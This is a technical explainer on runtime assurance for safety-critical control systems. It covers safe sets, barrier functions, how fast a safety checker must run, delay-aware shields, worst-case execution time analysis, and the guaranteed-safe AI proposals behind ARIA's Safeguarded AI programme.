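# How fast a safety check must run, and how to divide proof work between design time and run time

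## What does it mean to split a safety proof between design time and run time?

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a machine will never reach an unacceptable state, as long as the machine and its surroundings behave as a stated model describes. Engineers traditionally finish the proof at design time, before the machine goes into service. This is hard when the controller that steers the machine is a neural network or another program that learned its behaviour from data. Engineers have succeeded with particular networks, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that the complexity of learned controllers and the way they change often rule out a rigorous guarantee.

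One way round the difficulty is to leave the learned part unproved and put a small trusted program between it and the motors. The learned part, or untrusted controller, proposes actions. The trusted program, or checker, approves, changes or blocks each action before it takes effect. When the checker does not approve, a fallback controller takes over, which may be a simple control law or a stored plan. Engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance. In its classic form, called Simplex, the checker only switches between the two controllers.

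Part of the safety argument has to happen at run time, in the fraction of a second between a proposal and its execution. The rest can happen before deployment, and can take weeks on a large computer. How to divide the work depends on what the checker has to establish.

### One control cycle

Digital control runs in a loop. Sensors measure the state of the system, such as a car's position and speed. The untrusted controller proposes an action, such as an acceleration, and the checker tests it against the measured state. The actuators then carry out whatever the checker lets through and hold it until the next cycle. The time between consecutive control decisions is the control period. In Autoware, an open-source platform for self-driving vehicles, the part that makes the car follow its planned path has a default step of 0.03 seconds (Ishii, 2026, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining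 Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*).

Hobbs and colleagues write the checker as a function that takes the current state and the untrusted controller's desired input and returns an actual input. The actual input must be safe and, subject to that, should be as close as possible to the desired input. The function doesn't depend on how the untrusted controller works internally, so that controller could be a neural network or a human pilot.

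### Why an acceptable next state is not enough

Suppose a car is moving at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 41 m away and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. The control period is 0.1 s. The checker approves an action if the car will not hit anything by the end of that period.

The untrusted controller proposes to keep going at the same speed. In one period the car covers 2 m, so the next state is 39 m from the obstacle, and the checker approves. It does the same at 39 m, 37 m and so on, approving twenty times in all. With 1 m left, it refuses and the brakes come on, but the car hits the obstacle at about 19.7 m/s. The rule had already failed at the first approval, because even full braking from 20 m/s can't stop the car within 39 m.

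The fault lies in the car's inertia. Braking at rate b from speed v takes v/b seconds and covers a distance of v²/(2b). At distance d from the obstacle, the car can therefore still stop if and only if

d ≥ v²/(2b).

At 20 m/s with a braking deceleration of 5 m/s², the car needs 40 m to stop. Halving the speed cuts this to a quarter, or 10 m. At 20 m/s on a wet road that halves the deceleration, the distance doubles to 80 m. So b must be a deceleration the car can reliably achieve.

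Hobbs and colleagues work through the same example with b set to 1. They separate the constraint set, which contains every state in which the car has not hit the wall, from the smaller set of states from which it can still avoid the wall. States in the first set but not the second are inevitable collision states. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) makes the point for dynamical systems in general that a state can satisfy every constraint now and leave no way of satisfying them later.

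So the checker needs a safe set, which is a set of acceptable states from each of which some available control keeps the system in the set forever. Control theorists call this a controlled invariant set. For the car, the largest such set consists of the states with d ≥ v²/(2b). The states in which the car stands still at some distance from the obstacle form a smaller one, but a checker that confined the car to them would never let it drive. A checker's permissiveness is how much of the untrusted controller's safe behaviour it allows, and a checker with a small safe set has low permissiveness.

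The definition guarantees only that a suitable control exists, and the fallback controller has to supply it when needed. For the car, full braking is enough. An aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to end in something like a circling flight path that it can hold. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a fallback of this sort saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which had been on those jets for under two years, predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

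With a safe set and a fallback, the checker approves an action only if the car meets no obstacle during the coming period and is still in the safe set at the end of it. The argument for safety is an induction. The car starts in the safe set, each approved action leaves it there, and if the checker approves nothing, full braking leaves it there as well. At 41 m and 20 m/s, the checker now rejects holding speed, because that would leave the car 39 m from the obstacle, less than the 40 m it needs to stop. A real car needs a little more room because it keeps moving while the checker computes, so the proof in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) requires the minimal safe distance for one whole execution cycle.

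### Barrier function, reachable set and certificate on the car

The braking condition can be turned into a number that measures how much room is left:

h(d, v) = d − v²/(2b).

The margin h is zero when the car can only just stop in time, positive when there is distance to spare, and negative when a collision is certain. If the car holds an acceleration a for one period and covers a distance s without coming to rest, h falls by s(1 + a/b). Full braking (a = −b) leaves h unchanged because the car's stopping distance shrinks by as much as its distance to the obstacle. Coasting (a = 0) reduces h by s.

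A function of this kind is a barrier function if its decrease is also limited. The function has to be non-negative on the safe set, and the permitted rate of decrease has to keep the system inside that set. Schoellig and colleagues give the condition for a system that moves in steps, with x for the state: h(x_next) − h(x_now) ≥ −α(h(x_now)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0 and α(r) never larger than r. If α(r) = r, the condition only requires that h stay non-negative, so the untrusted controller may drive up to the boundary before the brakes are suddenly applied. A smaller α makes the intervention gradual. Suppose α(r) = 0.05r and a car is at 60 m and 20 m/s, so that h is 20 m. In the next tenth of a second, h may fall by at most 1 m. Coasting would reduce h by 2 m, so the checker rejects it. Braking at half strength would reduce h by just under 1 m, so the checker allows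 it. At 80 m, the checker would have allowed coasting too.

All of this assumes that the car's response is known exactly. A reachable set accounts for uncertainty in the world model, the mathematical description of how the system and its surroundings respond to actions. It contains every state the system could be in after a given time under that uncertainty. Suppose the car at 60 m coasts for one second, during which slope and wind can change its speed by up to 0.5 m/s in either direction. Without the disturbance, it ends at 40 m and 20 m/s, just inside the safe set. With the worst steady disturbance, it ends at 39.75 m and 20.5 m/s, but needs 42 m to stop. The checker may approve one second of coasting only if the whole reachable set lies in the safe set, which it does not here.

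A certificate is any mathematical object that is easier to check than to find. The function h is one. Checking it means verifying that d is never negative where h is non-negative, and that full braking never lowers h. Both follow from the formulas above. Finding h was also easy, because the car has only two state variables and an obvious emergency manoeuvre. For a walking robot, finding a certificate can be very hard, but checking it is still mechanical. A certificate can also cover just one state, such as a list of brake commands that brings the car to rest from that state. Checking the list only requires adding up the distances.

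### Four ways to divide the work

The most thorough approach is to prove everything about the controller in advance. For the car, the theorem would state that the network's own output never lets h fall below zero, for every state in the safe set and every sensor reading that could accompany it. No checker is then needed, and the network can act as soon as it has computed its answer. However, the proof has to account for the network's weights, which change with retraining.

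A proof about a safe set does not involve the network. Before deployment, engineers find the set and prove that the fallback controller can keep the system in it. During operation, the checker predicts the next state and checks whether that state is in the set, which for the car takes a few multiplications and a comparison. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the proof does not get harder as the untrusted controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat it when that controller changes. The difficult part is finding the set. The standard method for computing the largest safe set works on a grid over the state space, and Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At a hundred grid points per variable, the car, with two variables, needs ten thousand points, while a rigid aircraft with twelve would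 need 10²⁴.

Engineers can reduce that work by proving less in advance. They might prove only that a car at rest is safe, and have the checker simulate full braking from each new state to see whether the car stops in time. This defines the larger safe set implicitly. Simulation is usually feasible when computing the full set is not, and it adapts easily when the model changes. But Hobbs and colleagues warn that its predictions become more sensitive to noise as the simulated manoeuvre gets longer.

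Another way to divide the work uses the fact that a safety theorem is conditional. It says that if the controller and the vehicle meet certain requirements, no collision follows. Engineers can prove in advance both the theorem and the correctness of a monitor that checks those requirements during operation. Ishii took this approach with Autoware, whose steering and speed control were too complicated to prove anything about directly. Ishii therefore wrote a simpler model that allows any steering curvature and any acceleration within stated limits, and proved in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that a vehicle obeying the model stays near its planned path and reaches its target. The monitor then checked recorded runs against the model's constraints, such as whether the acceleration was within its limits and whether the target was close enough to the arc on which the vehicle was driving. In simulation,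 the software reached its targets to within roughly 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. Because Ishii's monitor worked only on recordings, it would have to evaluate the same formulas within the control period and have a fallback available to protect a moving car.

The last option is to search for a proof and check it for each action while the system runs. For example, the untrusted controller might submit its proposed acceleration with a plan for braking afterwards, and the checker would verify that the plan works from the state the acceleration leads to. This avoids having to characterise the whole state space beforehand, and the search doesn't have to be trusted because a wrong plan fails the check. But the search has to succeed within the deadline every cycle, and the checker must reject even a safe action if no proof is found in time.

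Real systems combine these divisions, and researchers use different labels for them. Four questions help compare the systems: which states and actions the guarantee covers, what assumptions it depends on, what users have to trust, and what they lose when the check fails.

For the car with its membership test, the guarantee covers every state with h ≥ 0 and every action that passes, however the network chose it. The guarantee holds only if the brakes deliver 5 m/s², the measurements are right, the check finishes on time and the obstacle stays put. If the obstacle may approach at a speed of up to V, the proof in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) requires an extra distance of Vv/b, which at V = 2 m/s adds 8 m to the 40 m. The car's passengers have to trust the checker's code, its hardware, the brakes, and the person or tool that verified the algebra,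 but not the network. When the checker refuses an action, they lose some time, perhaps a lot if refusals are frequent. The loss is far more serious if the car is already outside the safe set, because the proof no longer applies and full braking is only the best guess.

### The same question in guaranteed-safe AI

Most of the methods above come from control engineering. In AI safety, the question of how to divide the proof arises in research on guaranteed-safe AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a family of approaches with three common parts. A world model describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. A verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In the car example, the world model consists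 of the equations of motion with the bound on braking, the specification is that d never reaches zero, and the verifier is whatever establishes the induction.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read and check. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. They expect AI systems to do much of the proving. They base this hope on the asymmetry behind certificates, which is that finding an algorithm together with its proof is far harder than checking the proof. A few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to do the checking.

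The framework includes both static verification, done before deployment, and runtime verification. Under the proposal, a deployed system should also watch for signs that the world model is inaccurate and, if they appear, hand over to a trustworthy backup, because simply switching off the controller of a moving car would not be safe. Another suggestion is to verify outputs only for a limited period ahead and then verify again, which makes each proof easier.

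Their calculation gives another reason to care about the time span. If the world model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a car that decides ten times a second, an hour is 36,000 steps. With ε at one in a million, the bound after an hour is about 96.5 per cent, even if the proof has no errors. A run-time checker also depends on a world model, but it can start each prediction from a fresh measurement.

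The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took up and funded the programme. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the founding thesis of ARIA's funding scheme, describes a "gatekeeper" workflow that does most of the proof work at design time. AI systems help experts write the world model and the specification, other AI systems search for proof certificates, and a training loop produces a network that the proof search can certify for all plausible starting conditions. All of this happens before the network is deployed. As an alternative to certifying a single network, Dalrymple suggests that the deployed system could contain a verifier "fast enough to run in real-time", and notes briefly that this has different trade-offs. The thesis cites Black-Box Simplex, a design that checks before every action that a backup controller could still recover afterwards.

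The thesis does not spell out the trade-offs, but in a later edition Dalrymple says a runtime verifier can help when verifying all possible cases in advance "would require exponential computation". He also calls for a backup policy whose guarantees hold in a wider variety of situations, even if it performs somewhat worse. On this view, even a network certified in advance should have runtime monitoring to detect when the world departs from the model its certificate depends on.

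The programme has since changed course. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the selection of a team for its machine-learning part. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than expected, and that many of the abilities the team was to develop now seemed likely to arrive without it. The second version of the thesis followed in May 2026 under a new programme director. Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million originally meant for training models has gone to tools that AI agents can use to produce and check formal proofs, and that applications will begin with cybersecurity. Physical systems will come later. For those that run in a closed loop, Ammann still envisages a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the behaviour of the three together.

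## How fast must a safety check run?

The braking rule d ≥ v²/(2b) does not include the distance the car covers between a measurement and the response to it. The time a checker may take therefore depends on how much distance the car has beyond what the rule requires.

### The car's delay margin

Let L be the latency, the time from measuring the state to applying the action checked against that measurement, and let P be the control period. If the sensors measure the car at time 0, the action checked against this measurement takes effect at time L. The next measurement comes at time P, and the resulting action takes effect at time τ = L + P. If the next check fails, the brakes cannot come on before τ.

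Until then, the checker has to allow for the worst the untrusted controller could do, which is to accelerate at the car's maximum rate A. The car would cover vτ + Aτ²/2 and reach a speed of v + Aτ, and it would then need (v + Aτ)²/(2b) to stop. The checker may therefore approve an action only if

d ≥ vτ + Aτ²/2 + (v + Aτ)²/(2b).

At 20 m/s, with b = 5 m/s² and A = 2 m/s², the 40 m needed without delay grows to about 42.8 m if τ is 0.1 s and 54.4 m if τ is 0.5 s. The extra distance is (1 + A/b)(vτ + Aτ²/2), so each metre the car drives before the brakes come on adds 1.4 m to the distance needed, because the car may also be gaining speed.

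The same formula gives the deadline when the distance is known. Writing m for the spare distance d − v²/(2b), the longest tolerable delay is

τ_max = (√(v² + 2Am/(1 + A/b)) − v)/A.

At 60 m from the obstacle this is 0.69 s, at 50 m it is 0.35 s, and at 41 m it is 0.036 s. At 40 m it is zero, so even an infinitely fast checker could not let the car accelerate. A slow checker can compensate by intervening earlier, but only within the range of the car's sensors. If they first detect an obstacle at 50 m, a car doing 20 m/s has at most 0.35 s.

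The formula is cautious because it assumes full acceleration throughout. A checker that tracks which actions are already on their way to the motors can use a less cautious estimate. If the car is coasting and the proposed action is to keep coasting, a τ of 0.5 s requires 50 m.

Some systems use a cruder version with a single worst-case speed. Malik (2026), in *CIPS*, considers a vehicle following another in a platoon. The gap can close at up to 8.5 m/s and must never fall below 3 m, and the follower acts on new information only every 0.30 s. The gap can shrink by 2.55 m in that time, so it must be at least 5.55 m at each update. The radio link takes another 0.10 s to deliver a message, during which the gap can shrink by a further 0.85 m.

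### Where the time goes

Latency has four main parts: sensing, computing, communication and actuation. *You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) describes how each arises. Filtering noise out of sensor data and recognising objects in it both take time. Commands may have to cross a network. Large motors and hydraulic systems respond slowly even after the command arrives.

The checker can use only the time left over by the other parts of the system. For example, the car that sees an obstacle at 50 m has 0.35 s in total. A control period of 0.1 s leaves at most 0.25 s for latency. If sensing takes 0.1 s, the neural network 0.08 s, communication 0.01 s and the brakes 0.04 s, the checker has 0.02 s. Making the neural network faster would help as much as making the checking algorithm faster.

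Starting checks more often shortens P but does not change L. If each check takes 50 ms, a computer with several processors can start a new one every 10 ms, but the brakes will still respond to a state at least 50 ms old.

Control periods vary widely between machines. Franka Robotics' robot arms accept torque commands and return measurements 1,000 times a second, according to the company's *Franka Control Interface Overview*. Within each millisecond, a program has 500 µs between reading the measurements and writing the command, and the company warns that a slow network card, or a switch in place of a direct cable, can increase the delay. Autoware's path-following controller has a default step of 30 ms. A 10 ms check would take a third of that step, but twenty times the 500 µs available on the arm. To use such a check on the arm, engineers would have to approve a block of torque commands in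 advance, with a margin that covers the whole block.

### Barrier conditions for digital control

In continuous time, a barrier function h must never fall faster than α(h), but a digital checker tests this only once per control period. Robot controllers often run faster than 1 kHz, and engineers usually ignore the time between checks. In *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays*, Singletary, Chen and Ames (2020) tested lower rates on a simulated Segway that had to balance and stay within 0.5 m of a point. A filter using the continuous-time condition kept the Segway in the permitted area at 40 Hz, but not at 20 Hz or when commands took effect 30 ms late.

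They address the sampling gap by requiring the condition to hold at every state the system could reach before the next sample, whatever the input. This is stricter than necessary, because the system will follow only one input. But it keeps the condition linear in the input, so a standard optimisation program can still find the closest safe action quickly. With this condition, the simulated Segway stayed inside the safe set. However, a condition that is too strict can prevent a system from completing its task. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, developed less cautious conditions. In simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft changing its orientation, their methods completed both tasks in cases where earlier ones failed.

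If commands take effect a known n periods late, the checker stores the last n commands, simulates the system under them to predict the state in which a new action will take effect, and tests the action at that state. Singletary and colleagues prove that this keeps the system safe if the model is accurate. During the delay, however, the system runs without feedback, so any error in the model goes uncorrected until the next action takes effect.

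*Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (Kiss, Daş and colleagues, 2026) shows how much prediction matters when the delay is long. In the paper's simulation, a car at 20 m/s approaches another car 105 m ahead that is driving at 14 m/s, and its acceleration commands take 1.2 s to act. With a filter that did not account for the delay, the car broke both the distance rule and the limit on acceleration, because braking later meant braking harder. With prediction, the car braked exactly as it would have without the delay. When the prediction was based on a delay of 0.6 s, half the true value, the car again broke the distance rule. Adding a margin for prediction errors prevented this.

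The commands for the first 1.2 s are already on their way when the filter starts, so the guarantee holds only if those commands happen to be safe.

### How much computing time can a filter tolerate?

*Compute-Constrained Safety Filters with Neuromorphic Event Triggering* (Ogri, Owolabi and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on computing time for linear systems with bounded disturbances. It identifies two problems caused by a filter's computing time. First, the filter computes a new input for the system's current state, but that state will have changed by the time the input is applied. Second, the old input keeps acting until then, so it has to remain safe for that long.

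They measure safety with a residual r(x, u), which is the amount by which input u breaks the barrier condition in state x under the worst disturbance. If ḣ is the rate of change of h under that disturbance, then r = −ḣ − α(h). A residual of zero or less satisfies the condition, and a more negative one leaves more room. The limit uses these quantities:

- T is the time from the start of a computation to the moment its result takes effect. It must be at least as long as the slowest computation.
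- a bounds how fast the residual of the input now acting can grow. (It is unrelated to the car's acceleration.)
- b bounds how fast the residual of the new input can grow while that input waits to take effect. (It is unrelated to the car's braking.)
- κ is the width of a warning band, inside which the system must start its next computation.
- δ is the tightening. The filter accepts an input only if r ≤ −δ, instead of r ≤ 0.
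- δ_feas is the largest tightening that some available input can meet in every safe state.

Suppose a computation starts and returns an input with a residual of at most −δ. By the time the input takes effect, T seconds later, the residual may have risen to −δ + bT. The input must then stay safe at least until the next computation has delivered a result. That takes another T seconds, during which the residual can rise by aT, so the next computation has to start before the residual passes −aT. The warning band lies just below this level, between −aT − κ and −aT. A new input should start out below the band, which means −δ + bT < −aT − κ. Together with the limit on what the actuators can do, this gives

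(a + b)T + κ < δ < δ_feas.

A suitable δ exists only if

T < (δ_feas − κ)/(a + b).

Every term on the right comes from the physics or from the designer's choice of safe set, barrier condition and warning band. In Ogri and colleagues' example, a spacecraft approaches a target from about 10 m away. The growth bounds a and b are both about 0.134, δ_feas is about 0.0163 and κ is 0.001, so T must be under about 57 ms. They chose 50 ms. Shrinking the warning band to nothing would raise the limit only to about 61 ms. For a slower computer, this method offers no tightening that works across the whole safe set.

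Exceeding the limit removes the guarantee, but the spacecraft would not necessarily crash at 62 ms. The bounds a and b are worst cases over all safe states, and a particular flight may never come near them. In the simulation, which started almost on the boundary of the safe set, an ordinary filter that ignored the 50 ms delay violated the barrier condition for a while, but the spacecraft stayed in the safe set. It left only when it flew with no filter.

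The method also lets the filter run less often. Two counters, modelled on how neurons build up charge before firing, start a computation when the residual enters the warning band or when the input has drifted too far from the controller's intended input. In the spacecraft example, the filter ran 142 times in 120 s, compared with 2,401 times for a filter with the same tightening that ran every 50 ms. Four of the 142 computations were for safety, and the rest kept the spacecraft close to its intended control.

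### Converting a safety margin into remaining time

A scheduler that decides when to start the next check would be simpler if the margin were expressed in seconds. The car coasting at 20 m/s with 20 m to spare has a margin of one second.

Malik (2026), in *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control*, does this conversion for barrier functions in general, before deployment. Suppose that under the current control law h falls no faster than α(h), and that the certificate is valid while h is at least h_min. The certified remaining time is then

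Φ = ∫ ds/α(s), taken from h_min to the current h.

Φ is the time h would take to reach h_min if it always fell at the fastest possible rate. The real h may fall more slowly, so Φ never overstates the time left. This α must stay positive at the boundary, unlike the α in an ordinary barrier condition, which shrinks to zero there.

Malik illustrates the use of Φ with a new control law that takes 20 ms to compute and verify, when the current certificate has 19 ms left. A scheduler that knows only that the certificate is valid at the moment would start the computation and finish 1 ms too late. Malik's scheduler instead starts when the remaining time has dropped to

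L_reg + 2Δt,

where Δt is the interval between its samples and L_reg is the longest time needed to generate, transmit, verify and switch to a new control law. One Δt covers the possibility that the scheduler notices the threshold up to one sample late. The other ensures that when the computation ends, the old certificate will last until the next sample. With samples every 5 ms, the 20 ms computation would start at 30 ms. If a sample ever finds Δt or less remaining, the fallback controller takes over. The proof assumes that this switch is instantaneous, and that engineers have shown in advance that the fallback is safe in every state where it could happen.

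Malik tested the scheduler in a simulation of one car following another. The leader could brake at 6 m/s², and the follower had to keep a gap of at least 3 m. With allowances for measurement error and braking, the certificate required 5.55 m. Two simpler schedulers requested a new control law only after the gap had shrunk, one at 3 m and the other at 5.55 m. With both, the follower hit the leader at every latency and sampling interval tested. Recomputing on a fixed timetable was safe but took up to 625 recomputations in a run, none of them necessary. Malik's scheduler avoided collisions in every setting, as did one that simulated the cars' motion forward at each sample. Evaluating Φ took 2 µs, and the forward simulation took 121 µs.

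The experiment is a weaker test of latency than these results suggest. Malik's formula puts the trigger at a margin of about 0.25 m for a latency of 50 ms with 5 ms sampling. The margin in that run never fell below 0.44 m, so the scheduler never recomputed. It recomputed only in the two most demanding settings, three times in one and eight in the other. The saving in computing time is real, but 121 µs is a small part of a 5 ms sampling interval. The conversion would matter more for a system whose motion takes a lot of computation to simulate.

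### Delayed observation in discrete systems

When a system has a finite number of states, its checker is called a shield, and engineers can account for the delay when they design it. They model safety as a game against a worst-case environment and compute which actions in each state still let the controller keep the system safe. With a delay of k steps, the shield receives the state from k steps ago and the k actions chosen since then. It must permit only actions that are safe in every state those k actions could have led to.

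A table with an entry for every old state and every queue of k actions grows exponentially with k. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) uses an algorithm that keeps the table smaller in practice. It solves the game for a delay of one step, discards the states from which the controller cannot win, and then moves on to two steps. The discarded states would also be lost with a longer delay, so the algorithm doesn't need to check them again.

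They tested their shields in the driving simulator CARLA with steps of 0.5 s. In one scenario, a recklessly driven car and a second car approached a crossing, with over a million combinations of positions and speeds. Computing the shield took 13 s for a delay of one step and 167 s for a delay of three. With longer delays the shield braked earlier and for longer, because it had to prepare for moves that the other car often never made. There were no collisions. In a second scenario, with pedestrians, the car sometimes entered a state for which the shield had no safe action, because the discrete model did not match the simulator exactly. The car still broke no safety rule, but the shield could not guarantee safety in those states.

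A simpler experiment measured how much delay reduces a shield's permissiveness. A robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. As the delay rose from zero to three steps, the robot's average score fell from 42.5 to 26.8, and the shield's interventions in 2,000 steps rose from 91 to 122.

The longest delay a state can tolerate depends on more than its distance from danger. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, constructs a game with a state that is a fixed number of steps from an unsafe one but can tolerate an arbitrarily long delay. Similarly, a car parked a metre from a wall stays safe however old its measurements are, as long as it doesn't move.

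Larsen and Zimmermann study the harder case in which time is continuous and actions take effect some time after the controller orders them. In one example, a conveyor belt carries a box past a drill and a paint station to a piston, and the controller must order the piston's push either 13 or 22 s ahead. If the box spends 8 to 10 s at each station, it is certain to be at the piston from 20 to 24 s after reaching the drill, so the controller can order the 22 s push when the box reaches the drill. If the box may spend as little as 6 s at each station, no strategy works, because it may leave the piston before either a 22 s push ordered at the drill or a 13 s push ordered at the paint station takes effect.

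They prove that no algorithm can solve such games in general if the number of actions waiting to take effect is unlimited. If that number is limited, an algorithm exists, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially. They note that for discrete systems, delayed observation and delayed action are equivalent problems. In both cases the controller chooses an action before it knows the state in which that action will apply.

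### Which guarantees need a known bound on latency?

The car's margin, Malik's trigger and the delay-resilient shields need only an upper limit on the delay. The methods of Singletary and of Kiss predict the state by simulating forward, and simulating by the wrong amount gives the wrong state. They therefore need the actual delay, or at least a limit on the resulting error that they can add to the margin.

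Ogri and colleagues avoid this problem by making the delay constant. If the filter finishes early, it stores the answer until T seconds have passed. This turns an upper limit on computing time into an exact delay, but it makes every answer as late as the slowest one.

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (Paredes Salazar, Usevitch and Goel, 2025) presents a filter for delays of unknown length. The filter checks the constraints several steps ahead, assuming the input stays constant. In the paper's example, the system stayed within its limits when the filter looked further ahead than the delay. Engineers using the filter would not need to know the exact delay, but would need to know that it is shorter than the filter's horizon.

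A safety check's latency needs an upper bound, because one slow check can cause a collision even if the average latency is low. Suppose the car's checker normally achieves a τ of 0.1 s and approves full acceleration at 42.8 m from the obstacle, the shortest distance allowed. If τ is 0.5 s this time, the car will be doing 21 m/s with under 33 m to go when the brakes come on, and it will hit the obstacle at about 10.7 m/s.

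## How can one show that a checker always finishes in time?

Timing a checker on a test bench does not give an upper bound, because a later run could take longer than any of the timed ones. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023) reports ten runs of the same neural network on an NVIDIA graphics processor (GPU). They took between 16 and 54 ms, with an average of 24 ms. The code had no branches, so the differences came from the hardware.

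The checker's average running time shows how much computing power it uses over time. Its longest measured running time shows only that the deadline must be at least that long. To guarantee that the checker always finishes in time, engineers need a worst-case execution time (WCET), an upper bound on how long the program can run on given hardware for any input. The true maximum lies between the longest measured time and the WCET. *The Worst-Case Execution-Time Problem* (Wilhelm, Engblom and colleagues, 2008), the field's standard survey, explains that most programs have too many combinations of inputs and hardware states for anyone to find the true maximum by testing them all.

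### Computing a bound without running the program

No method can bound the running time of every program, because no algorithm can decide in general whether a program stops. Real-time programmers avoid the problem by limiting every loop and recursion. Static analysis can then derive a worst-case execution time (WCET) from the machine code and a model of the processor. Reinhard Wilhelm and Daniel Grund describe the usual steps in Communications of the ACM (2014).

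Consider a checker that applies the car's braking rule to up to 20 obstacles. The analysis splits its machine code into blocks that always run from beginning to end. The blocks and the possible jumps between them form the control-flow graph. A model of the processor supplies the longest time for each block. The times here are invented:

| Block | Cycles per run | Runs in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
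| Start | 10 | 1 |
| Test whether any obstacles remain | 4 | 21 |
| Read an obstacle from memory and apply the rule | 150 | 20 |
| Add distance for a moving obstacle | 30 | 20 |
| Skip this for a stationary obstacle | 5 | 0 |
| End | 8 | 1 |

The analysis finds an upper limit on the number of runs by working out which values each variable can take. In an example from *Timing Analysis of Embedded Software Updates* (2023), a loop continues while x is less than 5. Since x starts at 0 or above, the loop test runs at most six times. The car's loop test runs at most 21 times, once for each obstacle and once more to leave the loop.

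The last step finds the longest path by integer programming, with one whole-number variable x for the number of times each block runs. The solver maximises

10x_start + 4x_test + 150x_read + 30x_moving + 5x_still + 8x_end

subject to x_start = x_end = 1, x_test = x_start + x_read, x_read = x_moving + x_still and x_read ≤ 20. The equations say that the program leaves each block as often as it enters it. The maximum is 3,702 cycles, with all 20 obstacles moving. If the tracking software never reports more than four moving obstacles, the extra constraint x_moving ≤ 4 lowers the bound to 3,302 cycles, or 33 µs on a 100 MHz processor.

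These times assume that the loop's instructions are already in the cache, a small fast memory that holds recently used instructions and data. Suppose fetching them from main memory takes another 100 cycles. If the analysis proves that only the first round fetches them, the bound rises to 3,402 cycles. Otherwise, it must add 100 cycles to every round, which gives 5,302.

The best-known commercial tool of this kind is aiT. For the PowerPC 755, a fairly complex processor, Wilhelm and Grund report bounds typically about 25 per cent above the measured times, after an average of 12 hours of analysis per program. For simpler microcontrollers, the overestimate was below 10 per cent. The analysis steps have changed little since. *FreeSBee* (2026) uses a related tool to look for timing leaks in compiled code, for which a generic processor model is good enough. A safe WCET needs a detailed model of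 the particular chip, just as a safe set needs a model of the car, and Wilhelm and colleagues warn that manufacturers generally don't publish enough information to build and validate such a chip model.

### When a faster step makes the program slower

Adding 100 cycles for each fetch from main memory is valid only on a simple processor. Many faster processors have timing anomalies, in which a step that takes less time makes the whole program take longer.

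Wilhelm and colleagues describe an anomaly on the Motorola ColdFire 5307 in which a cache miss can make a program finish sooner. When this processor reaches a branch, it starts fetching instructions from one side before it has evaluated the condition. If it picks the wrong side, those instructions push useful ones out of the cache. A cache miss just before the branch can prevent this, because the delay gives the processor time to evaluate the condition.

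When an analysis of such a processor cannot tell whether an access will hit or miss the cache, it has to follow both possibilities, along with their effects on every other component, rather than assume a miss. Wilhelm and Grund say this can mean millions of processor states for a single average-sized block on a PowerPC 7448. They also point out that taking the time with no misses and adding a penalty for each possible miss can underestimate the true maximum.

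### Interference between cores

On a multicore processor, a program on another core can delay the checker by using the same memory. *A Per-Access Upper Bound for Shared-Resource Interference in Direct-Mapped Multicore Architectures* (Pedroni, 2026) proves that in one simple design with N cores, each of the checker's memory accesses waits for at most N − 1 other accesses. If the car's checker runs on one of four cores and an access takes 100 cycles, each access can wait up to 300 cycles. The checker makes 21 accesses, one for each obstacle and one for the loop's instructions, so the bound on its running time rises from 3,402 to 9,702 cycles.

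The proof requires a shared cache with only one possible place for each address, a single memory bank, and hardware that handles cache misses one at a time. Few commercial processors work this way. The figure of 9,702 also assumes that the loop's instructions stay in the private cache of the checker's core. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (Khelassi, Suchert and colleagues, 2026) shows why this assumption can fail on a Raspberry Pi 4. Whatever is in a core's private cache must also be in the cache that all four cores share, so if another core's data displace the loop's instructions from the shared cache, the instructions may disappear from the private one too.

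Wilhelm and Grund judged in 2014 that the analysis was too imprecise or too complex for most multicore platforms. The analysis has improved since. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examines in more detail which accesses can collide, and this cuts the estimated interference by 52 per cent on average and the estimated WCET by 9 per cent. Earlier methods had therefore overstated this interference by at least a factor of two on average. Another remedy is to keep programs that slow each other down from running at the same time. Khelassi and colleagues do this with standard Linux settings, but they choose which programs to separate partly from measured and predicted slowdowns, so the result is not a proved bound.

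### Neural networks and GPUs

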